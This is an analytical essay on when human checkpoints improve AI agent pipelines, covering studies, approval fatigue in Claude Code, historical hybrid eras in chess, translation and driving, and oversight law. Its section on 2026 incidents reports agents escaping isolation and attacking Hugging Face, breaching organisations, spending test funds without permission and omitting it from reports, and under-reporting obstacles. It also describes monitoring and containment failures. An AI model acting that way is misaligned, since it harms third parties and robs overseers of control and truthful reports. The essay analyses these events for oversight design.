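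An alternative is to give a person the steps that the agent does badly. People and agents shared 83% of their steps and nearly always did them in the same order, so a person could take over one step without rearranging the rest. In one data analysis task, the agent Manus got stuck looking for the right files. When a person collected the files first, Manus did the analysis correctly, and the pair finished 68.7% faster than a person working alone. This example shows a hybrid system beating both an agent and a person, but it is only a demonstration, because the researchers chose a task on which the agent had already failed, at a step that was easy for a person.

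They suggest dividing work according to how easily a program can do each step.

| Kind of step | Example | Who does it best |
|---|---|---|
| Readily programmable | Cleaning a large spreadsheet | The agent |
| Half programmable | Designing a logo | Unclear |
| Less programmable | Reading figures from scanned bills | A person |

The division of work between people and agents can change quickly. Wang and colleagues later got an agent to read the bills correctly by showing it how a person had worked through them one at a time. All of their agents date from 2025, and the newer models on the Remote Labor Index do noticeably better visual work. A company that hired someone to read bills because of these results might not need that person for long.

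The study also contains an often-quoted comparison of how people use AI. Freelancers who used it for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it, while those who gave it the whole task were 17.7% slower because they had to check and fix the result. The slower group is far too small to settle whether narrow components work better than agents. Only about a quarter of the 48 human workflows involved AI, and only a quarter of those used it for the whole task, which leaves about three people. They also chose their own approach, and the researchers suspect they were less skilled to begin with.

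### Light supervision in software and AI research

Some software projects now have very little human supervision. One engineer reportedly used about 50 agent workflows to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in 11 days. The port came to 535,496 lines. Reading that much code at 500 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would take 134 days, so the engineer can't have checked it line by line. Porting suits agents unusually well, since the old program shows what the new one should do.

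Anthropic rates how much of the work in its own research and development is done by AI. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that Claude "led" less than 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% by August. Leading means doing a task from start to finish under human supervision. AI either led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, so at least 64% was collaborative.

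These figures deserve some caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and benefits if customers believe that Claude can do advanced work. It is also hard to say what counts as 26% of research, since one decision about what to study can matter more than weeks of coding.

OpenAI's figures are less favourable to its agents, which makes them slightly more credible. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. The figure excludes tasks that failed even with help. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, for example, and needed help with 55% of those successes, they would complete only 27% of the tasks alone.

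*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested agents working without human help. It took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the human papers weren't public. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

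The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. Both agents proposed sensible ideas, similar to those in the original research, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Each dropped its most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent.

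The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, as instructed, which never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text instead of redesigning the experiments.

For this kind of work, a checkpoint where a person only rejects the draft might achieve very little, because the agents had already received many rejections. A researcher who chose a better dataset on the first day might have helped much more. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this, so it remains a guess.

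The study is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The researchers repeated the experiment on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first scaffold was probably not the main cause. Stronger models have appeared since, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

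### More agents, but no more firms reporting profits

In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

This could have several causes. New systems take time to pay off, and McKinsey's figures would not change if a firm that already reported a small effect doubled it. Human steps may also be limiting the gains, as they seemed to when developers wrote far more code but released only slightly more software. The figures can't separate these explanations, because they don't show whether firms used pipelines with checkpoints or left agents to work alone. They suggest that adopting agents is not enough to make a company more profitable within a year.

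Clients are also still paying people for work that involves AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Clients may be asking for AI on projects that were already large, so the finding doesn't show that AI creates more work for people.

### A general agent between human checkpoints

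In software, companies increasingly combine the two designs. A person typically approves a plan, a general agent carries it out without interruption, and the person reviews the finished work. The overall process is a hybrid system because the order of plan, work and review is fixed, but between the two human checkpoints the system works like an end-to-end agent.

Anthropic moved many of its customers towards this arrangement in August 2026. For most individual and team subscribers, a separate AI program, rather than the user, now checks each of Claude Code's actions by default (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). It lets safe actions through and blocks those that look destructive or hard to reverse. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in one session, the user has to approve actions again. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude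 apps.

Anthropic made the change partly because people were not reading the requests. Users approved 97% of them, but that could just mean that nearly all the actions were safe. To find out, the company showed 1,053 paid testers a request to run a clearly dangerous command partway through a session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the program blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is direct evidence of approval fatigue.

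The program and the human check together would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the 937 the program caught alone.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The experiment also measured only the catch rate, not how often the program blocks a safe action, which is the equivalent of a wrong override. And Anthropic sells the agent, so it gains when people leave it running for longer. But even if a careful engineer caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers did, the program would still catch many more.

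The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them. This suggests that people pay more attention when they have a real decision to make, though a rejection doesn't prove that the plan was bad or that the next one was better. A plan is therefore a more promising place for a checkpoint than a single command.

Some companies already give AI agents whole tasks and have people review the results. Anthropic reports that Adobe uses Claude to build and check the pricing pages on its website, and that Adobe's engineers review the finished changes. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning. Anthropic still recommends that people check an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

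It is less clear how far this has spread outside software. The broadest survey of deployed systems dates from 2025, when fixed workflows were still the norm. Programmers also have tests that most other professions lack. Companies can take autonomy away again, as OpenAI did when it decided in September 2026 to pause tool use by its most capable models. Where the mixed form spreads, people make fewer checks, but each one covers much more work. For example, an engineer who used to approve a hundred small commands now has to judge a whole night's work at once.

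## What human steps contribute to safety and accountability

A company may have good reasons to keep an engineer who reviews an agent's overnight work, even if the engineer finds nothing to improve. Someone has to be able to stop a system that does things nobody authorised, and someone has to be accountable for the result, but accuracy tests don't measure either of these.

### Bounded parts and what happens between them

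Developers can test each component of a pipeline separately on known cases, limit what it can reach, and switch it off without losing the rest of the work. In a systematic review, for example, the component that extracts trial results might only be able to read the papers it receives and fill in one table. It could get a figure wrong, but it couldn't email the trial's authors or change the search. If the figures look odd, the researcher can switch off that component and keep the screening results. An agent with a browser and an email account could do more damage, and testers would have to cover many more possible actions.

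This approach can work even if the researcher is no better than the AI at extraction, but only if the whole pipeline behaves as tests of its parts suggest. Drexler was not sure that it would, and warned that coupled services might develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors". He wanted some researchers to study how to design stable and transparent services, and others to use theories of agents to work out what such behaviour would look like.

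Feedback between components could cause this. Suppose a developer tunes the screening component to accept papers that end up in highly rated reports, and tunes the search component to find papers that the screening component accepts. If readers prefer clear findings, the system may increasingly select trials with large, clear effects over many rounds of tuning. It would act as if it had the goal of pleasing readers, although nobody gave it that goal, and testing each component separately might not reveal the problem.

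A human checkpoint doesn't necessarily prevent this drift. If the developer tunes the system on ratings from the person at the checkpoint, that person's approval drives the drift. A better check would come from someone whose opinions aren't used for tuning, such as a second team that redoes a few reviews from scratch.

Checkpoints can also become a formality. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code let a dangerous command through, and automation bias affects experts too. A checkpoint that is only a formality may even make accountability worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how people take the blame for failures of automated systems they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A nurse who has 30 seconds to approve each AI recommendation is in roughly that position, because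 the hospital can trace every decision to someone who had little chance of spotting a bad one.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California later said that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unplanned forum, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). About 700 of them took 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, whose security team then spent two weeks repairing the damage. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said that no human had directed it, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

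The forum is relevant to Drexler's warning because the agents connected with each other even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. It isn't a clear example of services turning into an agent, since each of them was already an agent.

Other cases followed. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations* (2026). AWP's *Nach Hacks* reports that models from Google and Meta also got into other companies' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents probed government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

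*OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a much smaller incident in which a research agent spent test funds without permission and left the spending out of its report.

OpenAI often learned of these incidents late. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of the four as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Reuters reported in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* that independent researchers found some of the industry's other incidents before the developers disclosed them.

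California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had made only 27 of those cases public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports rather than confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

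Autonomy clearly has drawbacks, but these cases are a poor guide to how large those drawbacks are for an ordinary business. Many of the cases involved unreleased models in tests, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were running without their usual safety guardrails. The figure of 80 also can't give a failure rate without the total number of test runs.

### Pauses, monitoring and isolation

OpenAI had begun pausing some of its work before the lawsuit. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how OpenAI withdrew staff access to a model trained for long tasks after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not predicted. OpenAI restored limited access once it could monitor whole sessions and give users more control.

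In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a new monitoring system. Automated detectors watch the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

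This is close to what Drexler meant by monitoring, with the useful rule that people don't have to prove something is wrong before they stop it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Expert review is much more expensive. In GDPval, it cost many times as much as the model's own attempt.

It is still slow compared with the agents. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so up to an hour could pass before anyone stops the work. The state says the Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days. If most of the 17,600 actions fell within that time, the agents took nearly 300 an hour.

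In September a model in training reached an outside chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models. AWP says the pause lasted eleven days, while California counts five, apparently because it starts from the announcement on 25 September. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

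OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, using stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had used AI agents to look for weaknesses in the few connections it had kept, and that they found some in almost every one. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found more weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

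OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to OpenAI's own safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A person who reviews only the finished work and the agent's account of it would therefore know less about what went wrong.

### Would approving each step have helped?

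There are several reasons to doubt that requiring a person to approve every action would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, even though an agent under that rule could not attack another company without someone agreeing to it.

One limit on human approval is the number of requests. A person reading each request for 30 seconds would have needed about 147 hours for the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face alone. The agents took many other actions in the same tests, most of them presumably harmless, and people who approve thousands of harmless requests tend to stop reading them.

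The tests also made bad actions hard to recognise. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find security weaknesses, so a reviewer would have expected to see agents looking for them. California alleges that a monitoring tool raised an alert about this activity on 27 June, and that OpenAI took it for part of the test and carried on. If so, people had a chance to intervene but misjudged what they saw. With an approval step, people with the same expectations would have had to make the same judgement.

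Judging one action at a time can also miss problems, because a single command may look reasonable even when the session as a whole is leading toward something the model shouldn't do. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI changed its safeguards for long-running models for this reason, and that the system now monitors the direction of a whole session and can pause it.

An approval step must also be impossible to bypass. OpenAI relied on isolation to keep the agents away from the outside world, but the isolation failed. If the approval requests had depended on the same faulty systems, the agents might have bypassed approval too.

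Approval could still have helped if OpenAI had required it rarely and in the right place. A request to contact an outside company should almost never come up in an isolated test, so a person who received one would have had good reason to look closely. Approval suits the smaller case of the test funds even better, because spending money is a distinct action that is easy to block until a person allows it. The approver should see the system's own record, since the agent left the spending out of its report.

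People can't use their power to stop a system if they don't know what it is doing, and the clearest failure in July was in monitoring. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it thought most risky and did not cover every test in which models used tools. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

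### What the law asks of a human step

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to

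- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Someone who isn't allowed to disagree with the software wouldn't meet that standard.

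Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve each output, so monitoring may be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows some exceptions to this rule for police and border authorities. The Act also sets no minimum rate for catching mistakes, so a company could give a trained person a stop button and still not know whether that person notices them.

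These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments known as the Omnibus. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

A California law signed on 30 September 2026 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, and GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces its text. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the system's output. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision. The employer must also give the employee written notice that it relied primarily on such a system and that a person reviewed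 the decision.

How much this protects workers depends on what counts as corroboration. An earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The final text lets the reviewer use the same data the system used. Suppose the system recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because a faulty scanner recorded too few items. A manager who checks the scanner's records will find that they support the recommendation. The manager would probably discover the fault by talking to the worker's supervisor, but the law makes that optional.

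The penalty is also only $500 per violation, which may be less than a proper investigation costs, although employers can face punitive damages and legal fees as well. The burden of proof may matter more, because once a worker shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to show that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. That gives employers a reason to record what the reviewer looked at and why they agreed. An employer with records like those from the PARIS trial runs, where some checkpoint decisions went unrecorded, would struggle to prove either.

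California enacted similar rules for other work. Hospitals and clinics may not let AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports that lawyers may not hand core legal work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI.

Ordinary liability gives a company a reason to keep a person only where that person is likely to prevent expensive harm, whereas the legal duty under these rules applies even if the person's review makes no difference to the outcome.

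### Staying with systems that don't act

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to building general agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system would generate theories to explain what it observes, and another would use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals of its own and would take no actions. In a systematic review, it might estimate how likely a drug is to prevent relapse, and a person would decide what to do with that estimate.

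Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. This would reduce the need for human approvals, so the proposal supports safer agents as much as it supports hybrid systems.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues for legal limits on AI. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence in one system. He would allow self-driving cars under suitable safety rules because they are autonomous but can do only one job. He proposes that governments cap the computation used to train any model at 10²⁷ operations, and the speed of running it at 10²⁰ operations per second. Developers whose systems combined all three properties would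 face the strictest liability.

Most pipelines with narrow components and human checkpoints would fit within Aguirre's limits. But people can assemble agents from parts. As Dai pointed out in 2019 about Drexler's services, someone could connect a system that only answers questions to a program that queries it for the next action and then carries that action out. A rule would therefore have to cover the assembled system as well as the model inside it.

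The usual reply to such proposals, which Gwern also makes, is that competition rewards whoever goes further. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. It adds that developers can't simply choose to get a docile tool, because training a model to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent.

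The events of 2026 largely support this reply. OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research and shelved a model it could have sold. But the September pause lasted less than two weeks, and the company released a stronger model within two months, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. When it resumed training, it relied on isolation and automated monitoring rather than people approving each step.

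Competitive disadvantage is a weaker objection to a rule that binds every competitor. From July 2027, a California employer that has a person check its dismissals won't be at a disadvantage to local rivals, because they will have to do the same. The agreement on responsible development that several AI developers signed at the White House in September doesn't assure them that their rivals will comply, because it isn't binding.

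## How long the hybrid stage lasts

Unless the law requires human involvement, the hybrid stage lasts until AI alone does the job so well that the human steps are no longer worth keeping. Where the law does require it, the stage can last as long as the law is in force. Chess, translation and driving have all had hybrid systems for many years, but the length of the stage has varied widely among them.

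### Chess

A program beat the world champion in 1997, but people working with programs could still beat programs alone for years afterwards. In freestyle chess, players may use any programs and computers they like, and a team of people and programs is called a centaur. In a large online freestyle tournament in June 2005, the Hydra machines, which had up to 32 processors and special chess hardware, failed to reach the quarter-finals (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005). Two amateurs with three computers won the tournament, beating teams of strong grandmasters (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). The amateurs were rated 1685 and 1398, like ordinary club players, so they probably won because they used the programs well.

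Programs soon caught up. In 2007 a 32-processor machine running the Rybka program by itself came first in a qualifying stage (Nickel, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*), but only sixth in the final (Nickel 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). Rybka's author, Vasik Rajlich, won the final, playing with his wife, an international master.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares the moves from all eight tournaments in this series, which ran from 2005 to 2008, with the moves of programs playing alone in the same years. It evaluates both sets of moves with a later program, Stockfish 4. Centaurs played Stockfish's first choice more often than the programs did, and took 85 of the top 100 places on that measure. However, their average error, the amount by which each move weakened the player's position, was slightly higher. The centaurs' advantage in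 move quality was therefore small at best, even in these years.

The last large test was in 2014, when 30 players could decide before each round whether to play as a centaur or let a program play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the results after 18 of the 29 rounds. In 96 games against programs playing alone, centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, scoring 56% of the points. They had played White more often, and adjusting for this lowers their score to about 54%, a lead small enough that it could be due to chance.

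Nickel also explains that people helped by choosing between programs that disagreed, giving critical positions more time and aiming for positions that the opposing program played badly. But they also made slips and used up time entering moves. In one game, a player accepted his programs' evaluation of the position as a draw and missed a winning attack.

People kept an edge for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs. Jon Edwards won a 2017 game with a new move that both people and programs had overlooked because it seems at first to lose a piece. He later won the 32nd world championship, but with only two wins, one of them from an opponent's clerical error. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, blames neural-network programs, which had made it very hard to win in the previous two years. Nickel (2025), in *Not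 all draws are the same*, reports that by 2025 about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments ended in draws. With so many draws, it is hard to tell from the results whether a person adds anything, and organisers have begun testing a scoring system that ranks some draws above others.

Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017) claimed that people added "absolutely nothing" to chess teams, after DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the strongest program of the time. The match didn't test this claim, because no team of people and programs took part. The blog's later post, *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), is more informative because it points out that the person's main job had been to decide which program to trust, and that a program now does this too.

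Gwern estimated in 2018 that the centaur era lasted "barely a decade" in chess and a year at best in Go (comment reproduced in avturchin, 2018, *Gwern about centaurs*). His figure for chess fits the freestyle tournaments, but people went on adding something for about 17 to 20 years after Kasparov's defeat in 1997. Go programs still lost a game to a top professional in 2016, but were far ahead of all top professionals in 2017. The human contribution disappears sooner when AI passes quickly through the range of human ability.

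One reader objected that games with fixed rules and no hidden information are a poor guide to other work. Gwern replied that the economist Tyler Cowen and Kasparov had used the same games to argue that centaurs were the future of work. That is a fair criticism of Cowen and Kasparov, but it doesn't answer the objection.

### Translation

The hybrid stage in translation has lasted for decades and continues. From the late 1970s, a program called Météo translated Canadian weather forecasts, and translators corrected its mistakes. This correction, called post-editing, became much more common after neural networks improved machine translation in the 2010s. According to Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025*, 90% to 98% of survey respondents who used machine translation or LLMs still edited the output to some degree. When AI-only translation failed, customers had often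 gone back to people.

Many of those respondents sell human translation, so they have an interest in saying it is necessary. Even so, *The status of post-editing in the language industry* (Lesznyák, 2026) cites a 2025 industry survey in which 43% thought AI might eventually replace translators.

Surveys of translators also leave out translation that nobody edits. Millions of people read foreign websites and messages through free tools and would never consider hiring a translator. Suppose translators edit a million pages a year, while unedited translation grows from one million pages a year to nine million. The edited share falls from 50% to 10%, but a survey of translators would show no change. Hybrid and fully automatic translation can coexist, with people editing contracts and drug labels but not restaurant menus.

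The quality argument for post-editing may also be getting weaker. *REBEAL* (2026) uses errors marked by human raters to rank human translations against AI systems in an annual translation competition. It concludes that the human translations used as references are no longer the best, and that automatic quality scores fail to reflect this. Many of those scores reward similarity to a human reference, so they can penalise a system for improving on it. The references may not be professionals' best work, and in some of the data only one rater marked each passage. But if AI drafts are now better than typical human translations, editors risk replacing good wording with worse.

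### Driving

Google began testing self-driving cars in 2009 with a person at the wheel. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, so the stage with a person in the car had lasted 11 years. Safety drivers were not always a reliable safeguard. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its driver was looking at a phone.

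Waymo's service is still a hybrid system, but human work is a very small part of it. A car that can't interpret a blocked lane, for example, can request help from a remote assistant, who answers or suggests a path while the car keeps control. This is close to Drexler's idea of consulting people only when the system is uncertain. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

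Driving also shows that end-to-end training and end-to-end agency are separate. Waymo built its system from distinct parts that recognise objects, predict their movements and plan a path, although it has since trained more of these together. In 2024, Tesla replaced most of its hand-written driving code with a neural network trained to turn camera images into driving commands, but owners still had to supervise their cars. When Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in each car. It began offering some rides without an employee only in January 2026. Waymo also uses more kinds of sensor and detailed maps, so its earlier start with driverless rides doesn't prove that separate parts are better.

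### What shortened or prolonged the stage

The three histories differ in how easily developers could measure success and how much a mistake cost.

| | Chess | Translation | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Win, draw or loss | Human judgement, or scores based on it | Crashes, which are rare |
| Cost of a mistake | A lost game | Slight for a menu, serious for a drug label | Possibly a death |
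| Unusual cases | Programs can practise on them | Ambiguous or specialised texts | Endless, and hard to simulate fully |
| Legal limits on removing people | None | Some, for official documents | Permits for driverless cars |
| Human role now | Little or none in playing strength | Editing where mistakes matter | Remote help |

Clear scoring shortens the stage because developers can find out quickly whether a person still helps. A chess program can play thousands of games in a night, but driving safety takes much longer to measure. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. Less serious crashes provide evidence much sooner, but they may not predict deaths well.

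Regulators can also bring people back after a rare failure, even when a system runs almost entirely on its own. Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that its driverless cars needed remote help 2% to 4% of the time. In October 2023 one of them dragged a pedestrian who had been struck by another vehicle, and California suspended the company's driverless permits. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi work about a year later.

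Most office work is more like translation than chess. A sales report, for example, has no objective score, and a mistake in it usually does little harm. A mistake in a tax opinion can do serious harm, and a legal reviewer may check the opinion. The hybrid stage will therefore probably end at different times for different tasks, even within one company.

### Will firms finish adapting before agents arrive?

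Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024) that firms may never get full value from the models that come before general agents. Using these models takes what he calls "tons of schlep", the tedious work of changing workflows and building software around them. He expected a later "drop-in remote worker" to be much easier to use, because it would join a company like a new employee, read the shared documents, message colleagues and work alone on projects for weeks. If adapting to the earlier models takes longer than building the remote worker, it will arrive before firms finish their hybrid systems, and economic value could jump.

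He thought AI would likely be able to do almost all remote work by 2027, but he acknowledged that this estimate could be far off. Progress could stall and leave "expert chatbots" instead of expert colleagues, and regulation could delay adoption in law and medicine.

Coding agents partly support his argument. Companies that already had code repositories and tests could start using the agents quickly, many without building an elaborate pipeline first. But an AI colleague, like a new employee, needs permissions, training and a manager who is answerable for the work. The agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026 gave companies good reason to limit what an AI colleague can access. The same general models have also made hybrid systems easier to build. A company can ask an agent for a plan, approve it, and review the result, with very little new software.

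Drexler also expects AI to get past the obstacles inside firms, but in a different way. In *The Bypass Principle* he argues that people overestimate obstacles because they can see them but can't yet see the ways around them. Companies can split a job into parts and automate many of them without automating the whole job. They can replace a slow process, for example by having AI systems discuss requirements with hundreds of users at once instead of in a long series of meetings. If a manufacturer won't change, a new competitor can offer customers the same parts, made with more automation. Drexler adds that AI can help design products that comply with regulations from the start, or find countries with looser rules.

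He writes that a system that is 90% automated could multiply human effort by ten. That figure, 1/(1 − 0.9), assumes that nobody checks the automated part. In GDPval, expert review took about 27% as long as doing the task. If people review the automated 90% at that rate, they spend 10% + 24% = 34% of the original time, and the multiplier falls to about 2.9. To approach ten, the company has to stop reviewing most of the work. The bypass principle therefore explains why hybrid systems may spread quickly, and also why their checkpoints may not last, since a company can bypass human reviewers too.

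The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect all of this to take much longer. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* say that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises their reasoning as a series of steps: researchers invent a method, companies develop products from it, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations, laws and norms change to make full use of them. Each step depends on progress in the earlier ones, so a much better model alone can't bring the last one forward. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their view, they also expect people to stay in control and to spend a growing share of their work controlling AI.

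Kapoor and Narayanan accept that agents can do some long tasks almost alone. They disagree with Aschenbrenner partly about what "alone" means. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, point out that the prompt was thousands of lines long. After the agents seemed to cheat in an earlier run, Google's staff added safeguards and started again. Google did not define what counted as human intervention or release the code. A customer who wanted a different operating system might therefore have to pay for much more human work than they would expect from the price.

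But slow adoption doesn't necessarily mean a long hybrid stage. A law firm that ignores AI until 2032 and then buys an end-to-end agent has adopted AI slowly but skipped the hybrid stage. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control supports hybrid systems more directly than their argument about speed does.

### How many months a checkpoint is worth

A rough calculation can show how long AI takes to catch up with a hybrid system. In the earlier example of 50 trials, checkpoints raised the chance of a correct review from 36% to 80%. Cutting the component's error rate by a factor of 4.6 would have had the same effect.

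If failures follow Ord's half-life model, a model's failure rate halves each time its time horizon doubles. The number of doublings needed is

log₂ 4.6 ≈ 2.2

At one doubling every four months, AI alone would match the original hybrid system after about nine months.

METR's January 2026 estimate of the doubling time was 89 days for models since 2024, but about seven months over the whole period since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, which is more relevant to reliability. The table also includes a slower rate, in case progress slows, and different catch rates for the person at the checkpoint.

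| Time for the horizon to double | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 80% | Catch rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 9 months | 17 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 15 months | 29 months |
| 12 months | 11 months | 26 months | 50 months |

A skilled reviewer can therefore extend the lead as much as a large slowdown in AI progress would.

After nine months, though, the company can also put the better component into its pipeline. The hybrid system then improves again and stays ahead, but each check prevents fewer mistakes. The next table assumes a four-month doubling time and an 80% catch rate.

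| Months from now | Correct reviews, AI alone | Correct reviews, with checkpoints | Checks needed per extra correct review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 80% | 13 |
| 9 | 81% | 96% | 35 |
| 18 | 96% | 99% | 145 |

If a check costs $100, the company pays about $1,300 for each extra correct review at first and about $14,500 after 18 months. The later price might still be worthwhile for a medical guideline, but not for a routine market summary. The figures leave out wrong overrides, which would eventually make the checkpoints harmful.

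### Recovering the cost of a pipeline

A company also has to build the pipeline before benefiting from it. Suppose a pipeline saves $50,000 a month compared with the old way. An elaborate version takes six months and $300,000 to build, and a simple one, made mostly of instructions for a general model, takes one month and $50,000. The company switches to an agent as soon as AI alone matches the original hybrid system, assuming a catch rate of 80%.

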